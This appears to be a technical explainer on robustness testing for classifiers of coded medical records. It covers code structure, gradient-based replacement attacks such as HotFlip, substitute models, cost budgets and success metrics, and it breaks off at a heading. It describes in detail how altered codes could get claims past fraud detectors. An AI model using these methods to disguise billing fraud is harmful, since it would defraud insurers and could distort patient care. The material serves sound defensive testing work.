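# Adversarial attacks on classifiers of coded medical records: gradient-based and language-model methods

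## Coded medical records and the classifiers that read them

An adversarial attack on a classifier of medical records finds a small change to a patient's record that changes the classifier's output but not the correct answer. The records are coded, meaning that they list diagnoses, procedures and drugs as short standard symbols instead of describing them in sentences. Hospitals and insurers train classifiers on these records to estimate who will develop a disease, who is likely to die or return to hospital soon, and which insurance claims look fraudulent. Testers want to know how few codes must change to flip a classifier's output. Researchers have mostly looked for these changes by following the classifier's gradients or by fine-tuning a language model to write altered records. Most published attacks date from 2018 to 2024 and target small models.

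### What a coded record contains

The record below is invented, but every code in it is real.

| Visit | Date | Diagnoses (ICD-9) | Drugs (ATC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March 2013 | 401.9 hypertension, unspecified; 250.00 type 2 diabetes | A10BA02 metformin |
| 2 | 19 March 2013 | 724.2 low back pain | M01AE02 naproxen |
| 3 | 11 January 2014 | 496 chronic airway obstruction; 401.9; 250.00 | A10BA02; H02AB06 prednisolone |
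| 4 | 2 February 2014 | 820.8 closed fracture of the neck of the femur; 401.9 | N02BE01 paracetamol |

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a paper on attacking disease-risk models, represents a coded medical record as a list of visits V = [v₁, …, v_T], where each visit is an unordered group of codes. In the paper's heart failure data, which came from insurance claims, patients averaged 38.74 visits, with an average of 4.24 diagnosis codes per visit.

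The codes in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) are hierarchical. Coding Ahead's *Hypertensive Disease (401-405)*, a lookup page for medical coders, lists 401.9 under diseases of the circulatory system (390–459), then hypertensive disease (401–405), then essential hypertension (401). The digit after the decimal point indicates the type of hypertension. According to Beckman's *How to Document and Code for Hypertensive Diseases in ICD-10* (2014), 401.0 is malignant, 401.1 is benign and 401.9 is unspecified.

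US claims use 401.9 only for care up to 30 September 2015, according to the lookup entry *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 401.9*. The current US system, ICD-10-CM, replaces 401.0, 401.1 and 401.9 with a single code, I10. Attack papers as late as 2024 draw examples from ICD-9, where swapping 401.9 for 401.1 is a valid edit, but that swap has no equivalent in a US record from 2026.

ICD-10-CM codes carry more detail than the codes they replaced. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (CMS and NCHS, 2026), which are binding in the US, allow codes of three to seven characters. In *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) use S72.001A as an example. It belongs to the chapter on injuries, within that to the block S70–S79 (hip and thigh), and within that to the category S72 (fracture of femur). The characters after the point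 can add the cause, exact site, severity and stage of treatment.

Drug codes in the table follow the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which has five levels. The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology's *Structure and principles* uses metformin as an example: A is the alimentary tract and metabolism, A10 is drugs used in diabetes, A10B is glucose-lowering drugs other than insulins, A10BA is biguanides, the chemical group, and A10BA02 is metformin. One substance can have several codes that look unrelated. For example, prednisolone is H02AB06 as a tablet and S01BA04 as eye drops.

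### From codes to a score

A neural network computes with numbers, so the classifier first converts each code into numbers. It uses a lookup table that holds one row of real numbers, called an embedding, for each code in its vocabulary. The heart failure data of Ye and colleagues contained 8,692 distinct ICD-9 codes, so a table for it needs 8,692 rows, each typically tens or hundreds of numbers long. Training adjusts the rows along with the rest of the network, and codes that affect the prediction in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings.

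Thukral and colleagues point out that most record models ignore the hierarchy of medical codes and treat each code as a separate symbol, so two fractures of the same bone start out as unrelated as a fracture and a cough. When they added the hierarchy to two kinds of model, performance improved significantly in 26 of 28 comparisons.

The network next combines the embeddings into one vector h for the whole patient. A last layer then turns h into a score between 0 and 1, commonly σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number into that range. If the score exceeds a threshold δ, the classifier makes a positive prediction, for example that the patient will develop heart failure. Classifiers differ mainly in how they compute h from the codes.

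A recurrent network processes visits in order of date. At each visit, it updates a running summary of the record, called the hidden state, using the embeddings of that visit's codes. Doctor AI and RETAIN, both from 2016, are early examples for medical records; RETAIN added weights that show clinicians which parts of the history influenced its prediction. A plain recurrent network uses the order of visits but not the time between them. The time-aware LSTM, which Sun, Tang and colleagues mention in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), is a recurrent network with a gated memory that also takes these intervals as input.

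A transformer processes all the codes together. Each layer recomputes every code's vector as a weighted mix of all the codes' vectors, with weights derived from those same vectors. BEHRT, an influential 2020 transformer for medical records, starts from a sum of four embeddings per diagnosis, for the code itself, the patient's age, the position and the segment. Many such models are first trained as masked language models, which predict hidden entries of a sequence from the entries around them. The training loss is the sum of −log p over the hidden positions, where p is the probability the network assigned to the true code. A hidden 401.9 contributes 1.39 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. This training requires records but no outcome labels. A network trained this way can also propose codes that fit a given place in a record, and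 *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020) builds its attacks on that ability.

Bag-of-codes logistic regression is far simpler and makes a useful baseline. It ignores dates and order, counts how often each code occurs, multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the products to get the log-odds of the outcome. Suppose code 496 has a weight of 0.8 and code 724.2 has a weight of 0.1. Replacing one occurrence of 496 with 724.2 then lowers the log-odds by 0.7, regardless of its position or the rest of the record. A tester can therefore find the five most damaging replacements just by sorting the differences between weights. This doesn't work for recurrent networks and transformers, because the effect of one edit depends on the other codes in the record, including those changed by other edits.

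The classifiers vary more in their uses than in their architectures. Ye and colleagues attacked models that predict heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. Thukral and colleagues predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) deals with survival models, which estimate the time until an event and rank patients by urgency. A successful attack could therefore move a critical patient down the queue for intensive care.

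### Adversarial examples

The target model, which many papers call the victim model, is the classifier whose robustness is being tested. An adversarial example is a slightly altered version V′ of a record V, where the target classifies V correctly but misclassifies V′. Ye and colleagues measure the size of the alteration by the number of diagnosis codes changed, and they set a fixed maximum. They count adding or deleting a code as a replacement that involves an empty symbol.

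Calling a classifier's output on an edited record wrong assumes that the edit did not change the correct answer. Anyone can see that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels are slightly altered, but a patient with a different diagnosis may have a different risk, in which case a changed output is not an error. Researchers usually keep the original label because it records what later happened to the patient, and they restrict edits to codes with similar meanings. How safe this makes the assumption depends on the codes. It looks safe enough to medical coders and modellers for a swap between 401.9 and 401.1, but much less safe for one between 250.00 and 250.01, which are type 2 and type 1 diabetes.

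### Why gradients work on images and stall on codes

The gradient of a function is a list of slopes, one for each input, that give how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. Training uses the slopes with respect to the network's parameters, while a gradient-based attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the input. A single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel.

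A simple image attack shifts every value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss L, the measure of the classifier's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. No single pixel changes visibly, but the effects of 150,528 small shifts add up. Images were the first mainstream target of adversarial attacks, and *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021) traces these image attacks to work by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014.

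The gradient-based recipe fails at its first step on coded records, because a code cannot be changed slightly. The diagnosis codes 401.1 and 401.9 are close as numbers, but their digits are only labels. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues note that the smallest possible change to a record is to remove, replace or add a whole code. *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) puts the lack of a usable derivative first among the difficulties of attacking such sequences, ahead of the limits on permitted edits and the variety of problems that an attack has to handle.

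Embeddings are real numbers, so a small step is possible there, but it may not land on a code. Suppose each code's embedding has only two numbers, with 401.9 at (0.20, 0.50) and its nearest neighbour, 401.1, at (0.60, 0.40). Following the gradient for a step of length 0.1 leads to (0.26, 0.42). No code has that embedding, and rounding to the nearest code gives 401.9 again, so the record is unchanged. Reaching 401.1 takes a step of length 0.41, and the slope measured at 401.9 may not hold over that distance. The gradient can still help the tester choose which codes to try, but the tester has to check each one by running the altered record through the target.

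Trying everything is hopeless, too. Take a record of 160 codes, close to the 164 that the heart failure averages above imply, and allow five replacements with ten candidates for each code, which are limits that Ye and colleagues used. The number of ways to choose five positions out of 160 is

(160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 820,384,032

and each choice allows 10⁵ combinations of candidates. That makes about 8.2 × 10¹³ altered records, for one patient. A target that scores 1,000 records a second would need some 2,600 years to get through them. If any of the 8,691 other codes in the heart failure vocabulary could stand in for the original, the count would rise to roughly 4 × 10²⁸.

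A greedy search needs far fewer trials. It tries all 1,600 single replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this on the remaining positions, for a total of 7,900 trials over five rounds. It can miss a pair of edits that have little effect separately but a large effect together, and 7,900 queries is still a lot to send to a deployed service that logs or charges for each one.

### How records differ from text

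Text is discrete, like coded records, and attacks on records draw heavily on attacks on text. But reordering the words of a sentence usually changes or destroys its meaning, whereas the codes of one visit form an unordered set. A classifier that reads the codes as an ordered string may still score the same visit differently when they are reordered. A test that counts reordering as an edit would therefore measure an artefact of the input format.

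Modellers treat the codes within a visit as unordered, but their order matters for billing. CMS and NCHS require coders to list an underlying disease before its manifestation, so Parkinson's disease comes before the dementia it causes. They also allow each code only once per encounter. Replacing 496 with 401.9 at visit 3 of the invented record would break that rule, because the visit already includes 401.9.

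Sentences also have no real equivalent of the timing of visits. The gaps between the four visits are 15, 298 and 22 days, and the visits differ in size, so some edits change the record more than others. Deleting 724.2 would leave visit 2 with a painkiller and no recorded reason for it, whereas deleting one of the three diagnoses at visit 3 would change the record much less.

The hardest difference to deal with is that people cannot judge an altered coded record by looking at it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020), by contrast, covers attacks on models that assign codes to clinical notes. In one of its examples, misspellings that any reader would spot, such as "hypertnesion" and "axiety", cut the precision of the model's top five codes from 1.0 to 0.2.

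Changing 250.00 to 250.01 at visit 3 alters one digit and produces another valid code, but the new code, for type 1 diabetes, conflicts with the rest of the record. Visit 1 still lists type 2, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues note that the two types almost never occur in the same patient's data. The drug column also shows metformin but no insulin, which patients with type 1 diabetes need. To notice the error, a reader has to know both coding systems and look back ten months, or across dozens of visits in a real record.

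Researchers therefore rely on automatic checks, such as allowing only replacements from the same category or only codes that often occur together. Another check could use the official coding rules. ICD-10-CM identifies pairs of codes, such as those for the congenital and acquired forms of one condition, that coders should not report together unless the two conditions are unrelated. A check that applied these rules to each visit separately would miss the diabetes swap, because the two conflicting codes appear in different visits.

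## Specifying the test: who could alter a record, which changes are allowed and what counts as success

Two testers can attack the same classifier and report very different success rates, because the rate depends on their prior decisions about who might alter a record, how much that person would know about the classifier, which codes the person could change and what would count as a success. All the attacks considered here alter the codes in a record that a trained classifier then reads. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) instead poisoned the training data in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, and the attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* put typos into clinical notes.

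### Who alters the record, and why

A provider that files insurance claims has the most obvious motive to alter a record. Insurers and public programmes such as Medicare use the codes on a claim to decide whether to pay and how much, and they increasingly screen claims with machine learning. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that adversarial attacks could plausibly enter practical use in health care, and they used billing as their main example. Their argument is based partly on documented behaviour and partly on conjecture.

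Providers are already known to choose codes with the payer's response in mind. Upcoding is the best-known form. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, cites the RAND Corporation's definition, which is coding a patient as more complex than the provider would if payment did not depend on complexity. This is not always fraud. For example, Medicare's fixed payment for a diabetic patient is higher if the patient also has congestive heart failure, and providers are allowed to record the second diagnosis for that reason if the patient has it. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites estimates that fraud takes 3% to 10% of US health spending, or just over $100 billion to almost $400 billion in 2019.

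Some of this behaviour looks a lot like an attack on a screening system. *Health Care Fraud and Abuse*, an account of a scandal in spine surgery, describes a complaint about billing between 1999 and 2005. Medicare carriers automatically reviewed claims that used an unlisted procedure code, so surgeons hesitated to bill kyphoplasty, a spinal procedure done through the skin, under such a code. Kyphon trained its sales staff to steer surgeons towards codes for open surgery on a spinal fracture, which also paid more.

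Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe a case in which nobody enters a false code. The Endocrine Society's website advised providers not to bill metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because payers were likely to refuse that combination, and to bill its component diseases instead. In the article's example, the payer denies a claim that lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity, but approves a claim for the same patient in which codes for hypertension, high cholesterol and high triglycerides replace the one for metabolic syndrome.

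Providers may start to compute such changes, but this is conjecture. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had yet to be found in health care, so their suggestion that billing teams might use them to get past fraud detectors was a forecast. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, a 2018 preprint by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, called upcoding "arguably" a form of adversarial attack, but its experiments were all on medical images and it labelled its fraud scenarios hypothetical. The billing cases are good evidence of motive, but they don't show that anyone has run a gradient attack on a claims model.

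There is less evidence for an intruder who breaks into a hospital's records. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite the danger to critical patients as a reason to test survival models, but the event they describe is hypothetical. People with legitimate access may also have motives to alter records. The 2018 preprint describes a hypothetical insurer that suppresses positive results to avoid paying for eye surgery, and the *Science* article describes a hypothetical doctor who chooses codes so that an algorithm will approve an opioid prescription for a patient who needs it.

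A test may also assume no attacker. Coders miss diagnoses and pick codes that are similar but wrong, and a hospital may only want to know how much these errors affect its classifier's output. A worst-case search is a poor way to measure this. In the experiments with typos in clinical notes, misspelling 30 words chosen by gradient cut the precision of the model's top five codes from 0.62 to 0.377, while misspelling 30 random words cut it only to 0.567. Even the second figure probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary typing errors, because the program still picked the most damaging typo for each word. A tester who cares about coding errors should sample them at the rate coders make them and report the worst case separately.

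### What the attacker sees

In a white-box test, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute its gradients. Ye and colleagues argued in 2021 that real attackers often lack this access, because companies train risk models on private data and offer them as cloud services that hide the parameters. A tester who owns the model can still run a white-box attack to see what a well-informed attacker might achieve. But more access does not guarantee a stronger attack on discrete data. The black-box method of Ye and colleagues outperformed an earlier white-box method on one of their three datasets.

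A black-box attacker may still be able to query the target, and how much the attacker learns depends heavily on what the target returns. Ye and colleagues assume that it returns the score. If deleting a code lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, the attacker learns that the code matters, even though the prediction has not changed. A provider that files a claim normally learns only whether the payer accepted it, perhaps with a reason for a denial. If the threshold is 0.5, the provider cannot tell a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 from no change. Each query would also be a real claim for a real patient. A test that allows thousands of score queries is therefore a poor guide to what a provider could do from outside, although it may describe an employee of the payer quite well.

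An attacker who cannot query the target needs data to train a substitute model. Some providers have suitable data because they keep their own claims and the payer's decisions on them. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* uses 678,881 claim lines sent to one US payer between 2017 and 2024, of which the payer denied 31.9%. A random forest trained on 26 features of these lines distinguished denied from accepted lines fairly well on later claims, with a ROC AUC of 0.865 (0.5 would be guessing). The model was meant to help providers correct claims before filing, but it could also serve as a substitute. However, it approximates the payer's whole decision process, and a fraud classifier might be only one part of that process.

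Published attacks often give the substitute better data than an outsider would have. *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, which introduced the DILMA attack, trained the target on the whole dataset and the substitute on half of it, so the substitute learned from records and labels that the target had also learned from. The two models did have different architectures, one convolutional and the other recurrent, which makes imitation harder. On insurance records, the target's accuracy was 0.99 and the substitute's was 0.98, but these figures don't show that the models agree about fraud. Only 1.5% of the records were fraudulent, so a classifier that labelled every record honest would have an accuracy of 0.985. A better check would be how often the two models agree on the records that the target flags.

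An attack can lose effectiveness when it is prepared on a substitute model. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked a classifier of skin photographs that was right 87.6% of the time. They reduced its accuracy to zero with white-box access, but only to 37.9% when they prepared the altered images on a separately trained network of the same architecture. For photographs of the retina, however, the substitute worked almost as well as white-box access, reducing accuracy to 0.01%. The loss evidently varies from task to task, so a tester who wants to make a claim about outsiders has to measure it.

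### Which edits are possible

An intruder with full write access could add, delete or replace any code in the database. A provider can choose only the codes on the claim it is about to file, and perhaps correct its own earlier claims, but it cannot delete a claim that another hospital filed. Fursov and colleagues similarly note that a bank customer who wants a better credit score cannot remove a transaction from the bank's history but can add new ones. Their attack, CASCADA, accepts a list of permitted operations, which can be limited to additions.

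Restricting the operations may not protect the classifier much. When Fursov and colleagues ran CASCADA on news headlines, accuracy dropped by 0.62 both with no restriction and with only additions allowed, though the restriction raised the average edit distance from 0.39 to 0.51 of the length of the text. They ran this test only on headlines, against a logistic regression on word frequencies, so the result may not hold for a recurrent network that classifies claims.

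Clinical papers more often limit which codes may replace which. Ye and colleagues use a category rule, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues add a co-occurrence rule to it. Both rules are meant to keep the altered record plausible. They do not specify what a particular person could change, so a tester has to decide that separately.

A more general way to write down an attacker's abilities is to put a price on every change. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, do this for tables of data such as bank transactions. For each column i, they list the cost cᵢ of changing one value into another. The cost is infinite if the change is impossible, and a change may cost more in one direction than in the other. The attacker may make any set of changes whose total cost stays within a budget ε:

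c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε

For a provider, a tester might set the cost at 1 for adding a code to the current claim, 5 for amending one of its own earlier claims and infinity for changing anyone else's. With a budget of 6, the provider could add six codes, or amend one old claim and add one code. These numbers are invented, and real ones would have to come from someone who knows how claims departments and auditors work. Kireev and colleagues used tables with a fixed set of columns, so a version for records also needs costs for inserting and deleting codes.

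Not every clinical paper shares the view of attacks behind the cost model. Kireev and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants money cares about the cost of a change, and that similarity to the original is not necessarily a meaningful limit for tabular data. This is convincing for fraud, where a large change that costs nothing and passes the detector is a real threat. It is less convincing for a model that predicts heart failure, because a low-cost edit can turn the record into that of a different patient, for whom the new prediction may be correct.

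### Counting edits and successes

The basic measure of change is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The CASCADA and DILMA papers call it word error rate, or WER. To compare records of different lengths, Fursov and colleagues also divide it by the length of the longer sequence. Two edits give a normalised distance of 0.33 for a record of six codes, but 0.012 for a heart failure record of 164 codes, which is about the average length in Ye and colleagues' data. Neither measure reflects how codes are grouped into visits, so swapping two neighbouring codes within one visit counts as two edits.

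Papers calculate an attack's success rate with different denominators. Suppose a target classifies 800 of 1,000 records correctly, and an attack changes its predictions for 400 of those and for 50 of the 200 it had wrong. Ye and colleagues define an attack only for records that the target first classified correctly, which makes the success rate 400 out of 800, or 50%. Counting every changed prediction among all the records gives 45%. With only two classes, the 50 changed predictions that were wrong become right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 45%, a drop of 35 points. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states its denominator.

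Some measures use the classifier's scores directly and need no threshold. The simplest is the average fall in the probability that the target gives to the true class. Another is the drop in ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive record scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A classifier that guesses has a ROC AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair the wrong way round has 0. An attack can push ROC AUC well below 0.5. The white-box attacks on images in 2018 brought it to 0.000.

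Survival models need a different measure because they predict a time instead of a class. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues use the concordance index, which is the share of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties again counting half. They include only pairs where the data show which patient had the event first, and leave out those where neither had it during observation because their order is unknown. They also record the mean absolute error of the predicted times. An attack on such a model succeeds if it reverses the order of two patients, even if both predicted times remain fairly accurate.

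Other measures score how natural the altered record looks. Log perplexity is the average of −log p over the codes in a record, where p is the probability that a masked language model gives each code. The same quantity, −log p, is the model's training loss. A value of 1.39 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among four equally likely codes. Low values mean the record resembles those the model learned from. But a common diagnosis is usually more probable than a rare one, so replacing a patient's true rare disease with a false common one can improve the score. The measure also favours attacks that use a similar language model to write the altered record.

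Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues consider counting edits too simple, because some codes are more informative about a patient than others. They instead compare embeddings of the whole record. An encoder that includes a transformer and uses the hierarchy of medical codes turns the original and altered records into two vectors, and the attack must keep the cosine similarity between them above a threshold θ.

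This is an improvement on counting, but it depends on whether the encoder has learned the right distinctions. Their encoder was trained on a survival task, much like the models under attack. If the encoder and the target both fail to distinguish two codes, a serious change to the record may be measured as small. A tester could guard against this by using an encoder trained on different data for a different purpose, and by checking that it separates pairs of codes that doctors consider different.

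### Two scores with the same name

The CASCADA and DILMA papers both report a normalised accuracy drop, or NAD, which combines success and edit distance in one number. They define it differently. Fursov and colleagues average over the set Z of records that the target first classified correctly:

NAD (CASCADA) = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[prediction changed] × (L − WER) / (L − 1)

Here L is the length of the original or the altered record, whichever is longer, and the bracket is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 if it did not. The DILMA paper averages over all N records, including those that the target had wrong to begin with:

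NAD (DILMA) = (1/N) Σ 1[prediction changed] / WER

If two edits change the prediction on a record of length 6, the first formula gives (6 − 2) / (6 − 1) = 0.8 and the second gives 1/2 = 0.5. Both formulas give 1 for a single edit, but they usually differ when there are more edits.

| Edits | CASCADA formula, L = 6 | CASCADA formula, L = 164 | DILMA formula, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
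| 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

On long records, the CASCADA formula hardly penalises extra edits, while the DILMA formula halves the credit at the second edit whatever the record's length. The two formulas can therefore rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose the target classifies ten records of length 6 correctly. One attack changes all ten predictions with three edits each, and another changes five predictions with one edit each. The first attack scores higher under the CASCADA formula (0.60 against 0.50), but lower under the DILMA formula (0.33 against 0.50). NAD values from the two papers therefore cannot be compared, even where both concern insurance records.

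NAD can also give the same score to different results within a single paper. A NAD of 0.5 for DILMA could mean that one edit changed half the predictions or that two edits changed all of them, and a hospital would worry about these results for different reasons. Fursov and colleagues themselves say that NAD puts too much emphasis on edit distance when comparing attacks. It is better to report the success rate at each number of edits.

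### Whether the correct answer has stayed the same

An edit does not produce an adversarial example if it changes the condition the record describes, and counting edits does not show whether it has. For example, a limit of two edits would allow replacing 820.8 with 820.9, a single edit that turns a closed hip fracture into an open one, in which the skin is broken. The same limit would forbid replacing metabolic syndrome with its component diseases, which leaves the patient's condition the same but takes three edits on a claim that ends up with five codes, a normalised distance of 0.6.

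Falsifying a code changes the record but not the patient's real risk, so the original label is in a sense still correct. But the classifier's only input is the record. If the record now describes a sicker person, even a perfect model would give a higher score, and the remedy is to prevent the falsification. Robustness usually means not responding to edits that should make no difference, such as a different choice among codes that all fit the patient.

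Fraud labels raise a further difficulty because the correct label depends on the claims themselves, so editing a claim can change it. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review of published cases, mentions a patient who came for a tetanus booster. The nurse billed an office visit for a medical problem, and the claim listed back pain, which the patient denied having. If an attack deleted the visit and the back pain, the remaining claim would be honest, and a detector that passed it would be right. Similarly, adding a drug that nobody dispensed to an honest record makes it false. A valid attack on a fraud detector must disguise the fraud without removing it.

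To tell whether an edit disguised a fraud or removed it, a tester must know which entries are false. The insurance data in the CASCADA paper have only one label for each patient's whole sequence, so they don't identify the false entries. Some of the "successes" on such data may be correct decisions about records that the edit made honest or fraudulent, and it is impossible to tell how many from the labels alone.

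For clinical predictions, a review by clinicians would supply much of what edit counts and embeddings leave out. The reviewers would see pairs of records without knowing which was the original. Some pairs should contain random edits, as a control. For each pair, they would judge whether both records are believable, whether both could describe the same patient, and whether the difference should change the prediction. The last judgement matters most, because two believable records may still call for different estimates of risk.

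The tester could then count only the altered records that pass the review. If an attack changes 50% of predictions and clinicians accept 60% of a sample of its successes, the valid success rate is about 30%. With a random sample of 100 successes, the 60% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a serious weakness from an artefact of careless edits.

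At least two clinicians should judge each pair, because they will sometimes disagree. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the right diagnosis is often ambiguous and that attackers could deliberately choose borderline cases. The reviewers also need the meaning of each code written out, because a tired reviewer with a hundred pairs to read will miss some one-digit errors. Such an error was printed in *Science*, where the illustration of the metabolic syndrome claim gives 401.0 as the code for benign hypertension, but that is the code for the malignant form. For fraud, somebody also has to compare the claims with what the provider actually did.

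### Which way the prediction changes

A fraud detector can err by passing a fraudulent record, so that the insurer pays money it does not owe, or by flagging an honest one, which can delay payment and put a provider or patient under suspicion. A dishonest provider wants the first error. The second is more likely to come from coding mistakes or from a payer looking for reasons to refuse. Kireev and colleagues note that popular benchmarks count a change to any wrong class equally, although an attacker usually wants one particular change, such as getting a fraudulent transaction classified as legitimate.

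A single success rate can be misleading when fraud is rare. Suppose the target correctly classifies 10,000 records, of which 150 (1.5%) are fraudulent and 9,850 are honest. An attack that hides all 150 frauds has a success rate of only 1.5% over the whole set. An attack that hides no frauds but gets a tenth of the honest records flagged has a rate of 9.85%, more than six times as high, though it would be useless to anyone trying to commit fraud. Both versions of NAD have the same problem because they average over the two classes.

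ROC AUC also mixes the two directions if the tester alters both classes before calculating it. Altering only the fraudulent records shows how well fraudulent claims can be disguised as ordinary ones. The tester can then alter only the honest records to measure false alarms. In their work on poisoned data, Joe and colleagues used separate experiments to measure false alarms and missed detections of patients at risk of death, and found similar rates.

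Separate figures should still be reported alongside the detection rate before the attack. If a detector catches 60 of 150 frauds and an attack hides 30 of those 60, the attack has a success rate of 50% and the detection rate falls from 40% to 20%. If the detector had caught only two frauds, an attack that hid both would have a success rate of 100% but would hardly affect the insurer. A random sample of 1,000 records would contain about 15 frauds, and the detector may miss many of them before any attack, so the tester should sample fraudulent records separately and in much larger numbers.

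## Replacing codes one at a time with the help of gradients

A tester with white-box access can rank all possible replacements without running the classifier on each one. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every embedding in the record, and the tester can use these gradients to rank the replacements. The simplest gradient attacks make the top-ranked replacement, run the altered record through the classifier, and repeat until the prediction changes or they reach the edit limit. These attacks differ mainly in how they compute the ranking from the gradients.

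### From slopes to a ranking

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself, so the chain rule, which backward passes rely on, does not apply to it directly. Papernot and colleagues removed this loop by unfolding the network. For a 71-word review, the unfolded network is a chain of 71 copies of one cell, each passing its state to the next. A backward pass along the chain then gives 128 slopes for each word, one for each number in the word's embedding.

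The slopes give a direction in which to move each word's embedding, but the replacement must be one of the 10,000 words in the dictionary. Papernot and colleagues therefore used only the signs of the slopes, which show whether each of the 128 numbers in a word's embedding should rise or fall to lower the score of the predicted class. They then searched the dictionary for the word whose embedding differed from the original in the most similar pattern of rises and falls. They replaced words this way, one at a time, until the prediction changed.

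They changed the prediction on all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06. But the network was 100% accurate on those reviews and only 78.21% accurate on test reviews, so it had probably memorised some of them, and the figure may not hold for new text. The replacements were also unrestricted, and one altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", with "Excellent" in place of "I". An equally unrestricted search on a coded record could replace the code for a cough with the code for a fracture.

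Signs also discard information, because a coordinate with a slope of 0.001 counts as much as one with a slope of 0.4. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the sizes. Their attack, which later became a baseline for attacks on insurance records, represents each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which symbol it is. Replacing symbol a with symbol b moves the 1, and the estimated change in the loss is the slope at b minus the slope at a. Since a classifier looks up embeddings by multiplying one-hot vectors by its table, the estimate for codes is

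gain(a → b) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two codes and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Suppose the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) and the current code's embedding is (1, 0).

| Candidate's embedding | Move from (1, 0) | Estimated gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 |

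The tester would choose the second candidate. Matching the signs of the changes to those of the gradient would not have separated the two candidates. To raise the loss, the first coordinate should rise and the second should fall, and each candidate moves exactly one of them in the right direction.

A record of 160 codes with a vocabulary of 8,692, as in Ye and colleagues' heart failure data, has 160 × 8,691 = 1,390,560 possible single replacements. Testing each one takes a forward pass. HotFlip estimates the gain from every replacement with only one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication by the embedding table.

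Ebrahimi and colleagues also handled insertions and deletions, treating each as a series of replacements because it shifts every later letter in the string. If a classifier of coded records sums the embeddings of the codes in a visit, nothing shifts, and every code in the visit has the same gradient. The estimated gain is then e_b · ∇L for adding code b and −e_a · ∇L for deleting code a. In the example, adding the code at (2, 1) gains 0.6 and deleting the current code gains −0.4, which sum to the replacement's gain of 0.2. A provider who can only add codes to a claim would rank them by e_b · ∇L.

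Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a network that sorted news articles into four topics, changing at most 10% of the characters. They fooled it on more than 90% of the articles, even when they counted only wrong predictions made with a confidence of 0.9. Crowd workers could still sort the altered articles, with a median accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 87.49% on the originals.

A medical code is more like a word than a letter, though, because replacing it gives another valid code with its own meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on whole words, using a classifier that predicts the sentiment of film reviews. They required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and their embeddings to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they excluded very common words. Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, or 2%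 of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. This result is more relevant to testing clinical models, where restricting replacements to similar codes could likewise remove most of an attack's apparent success.

### Choosing several replacements

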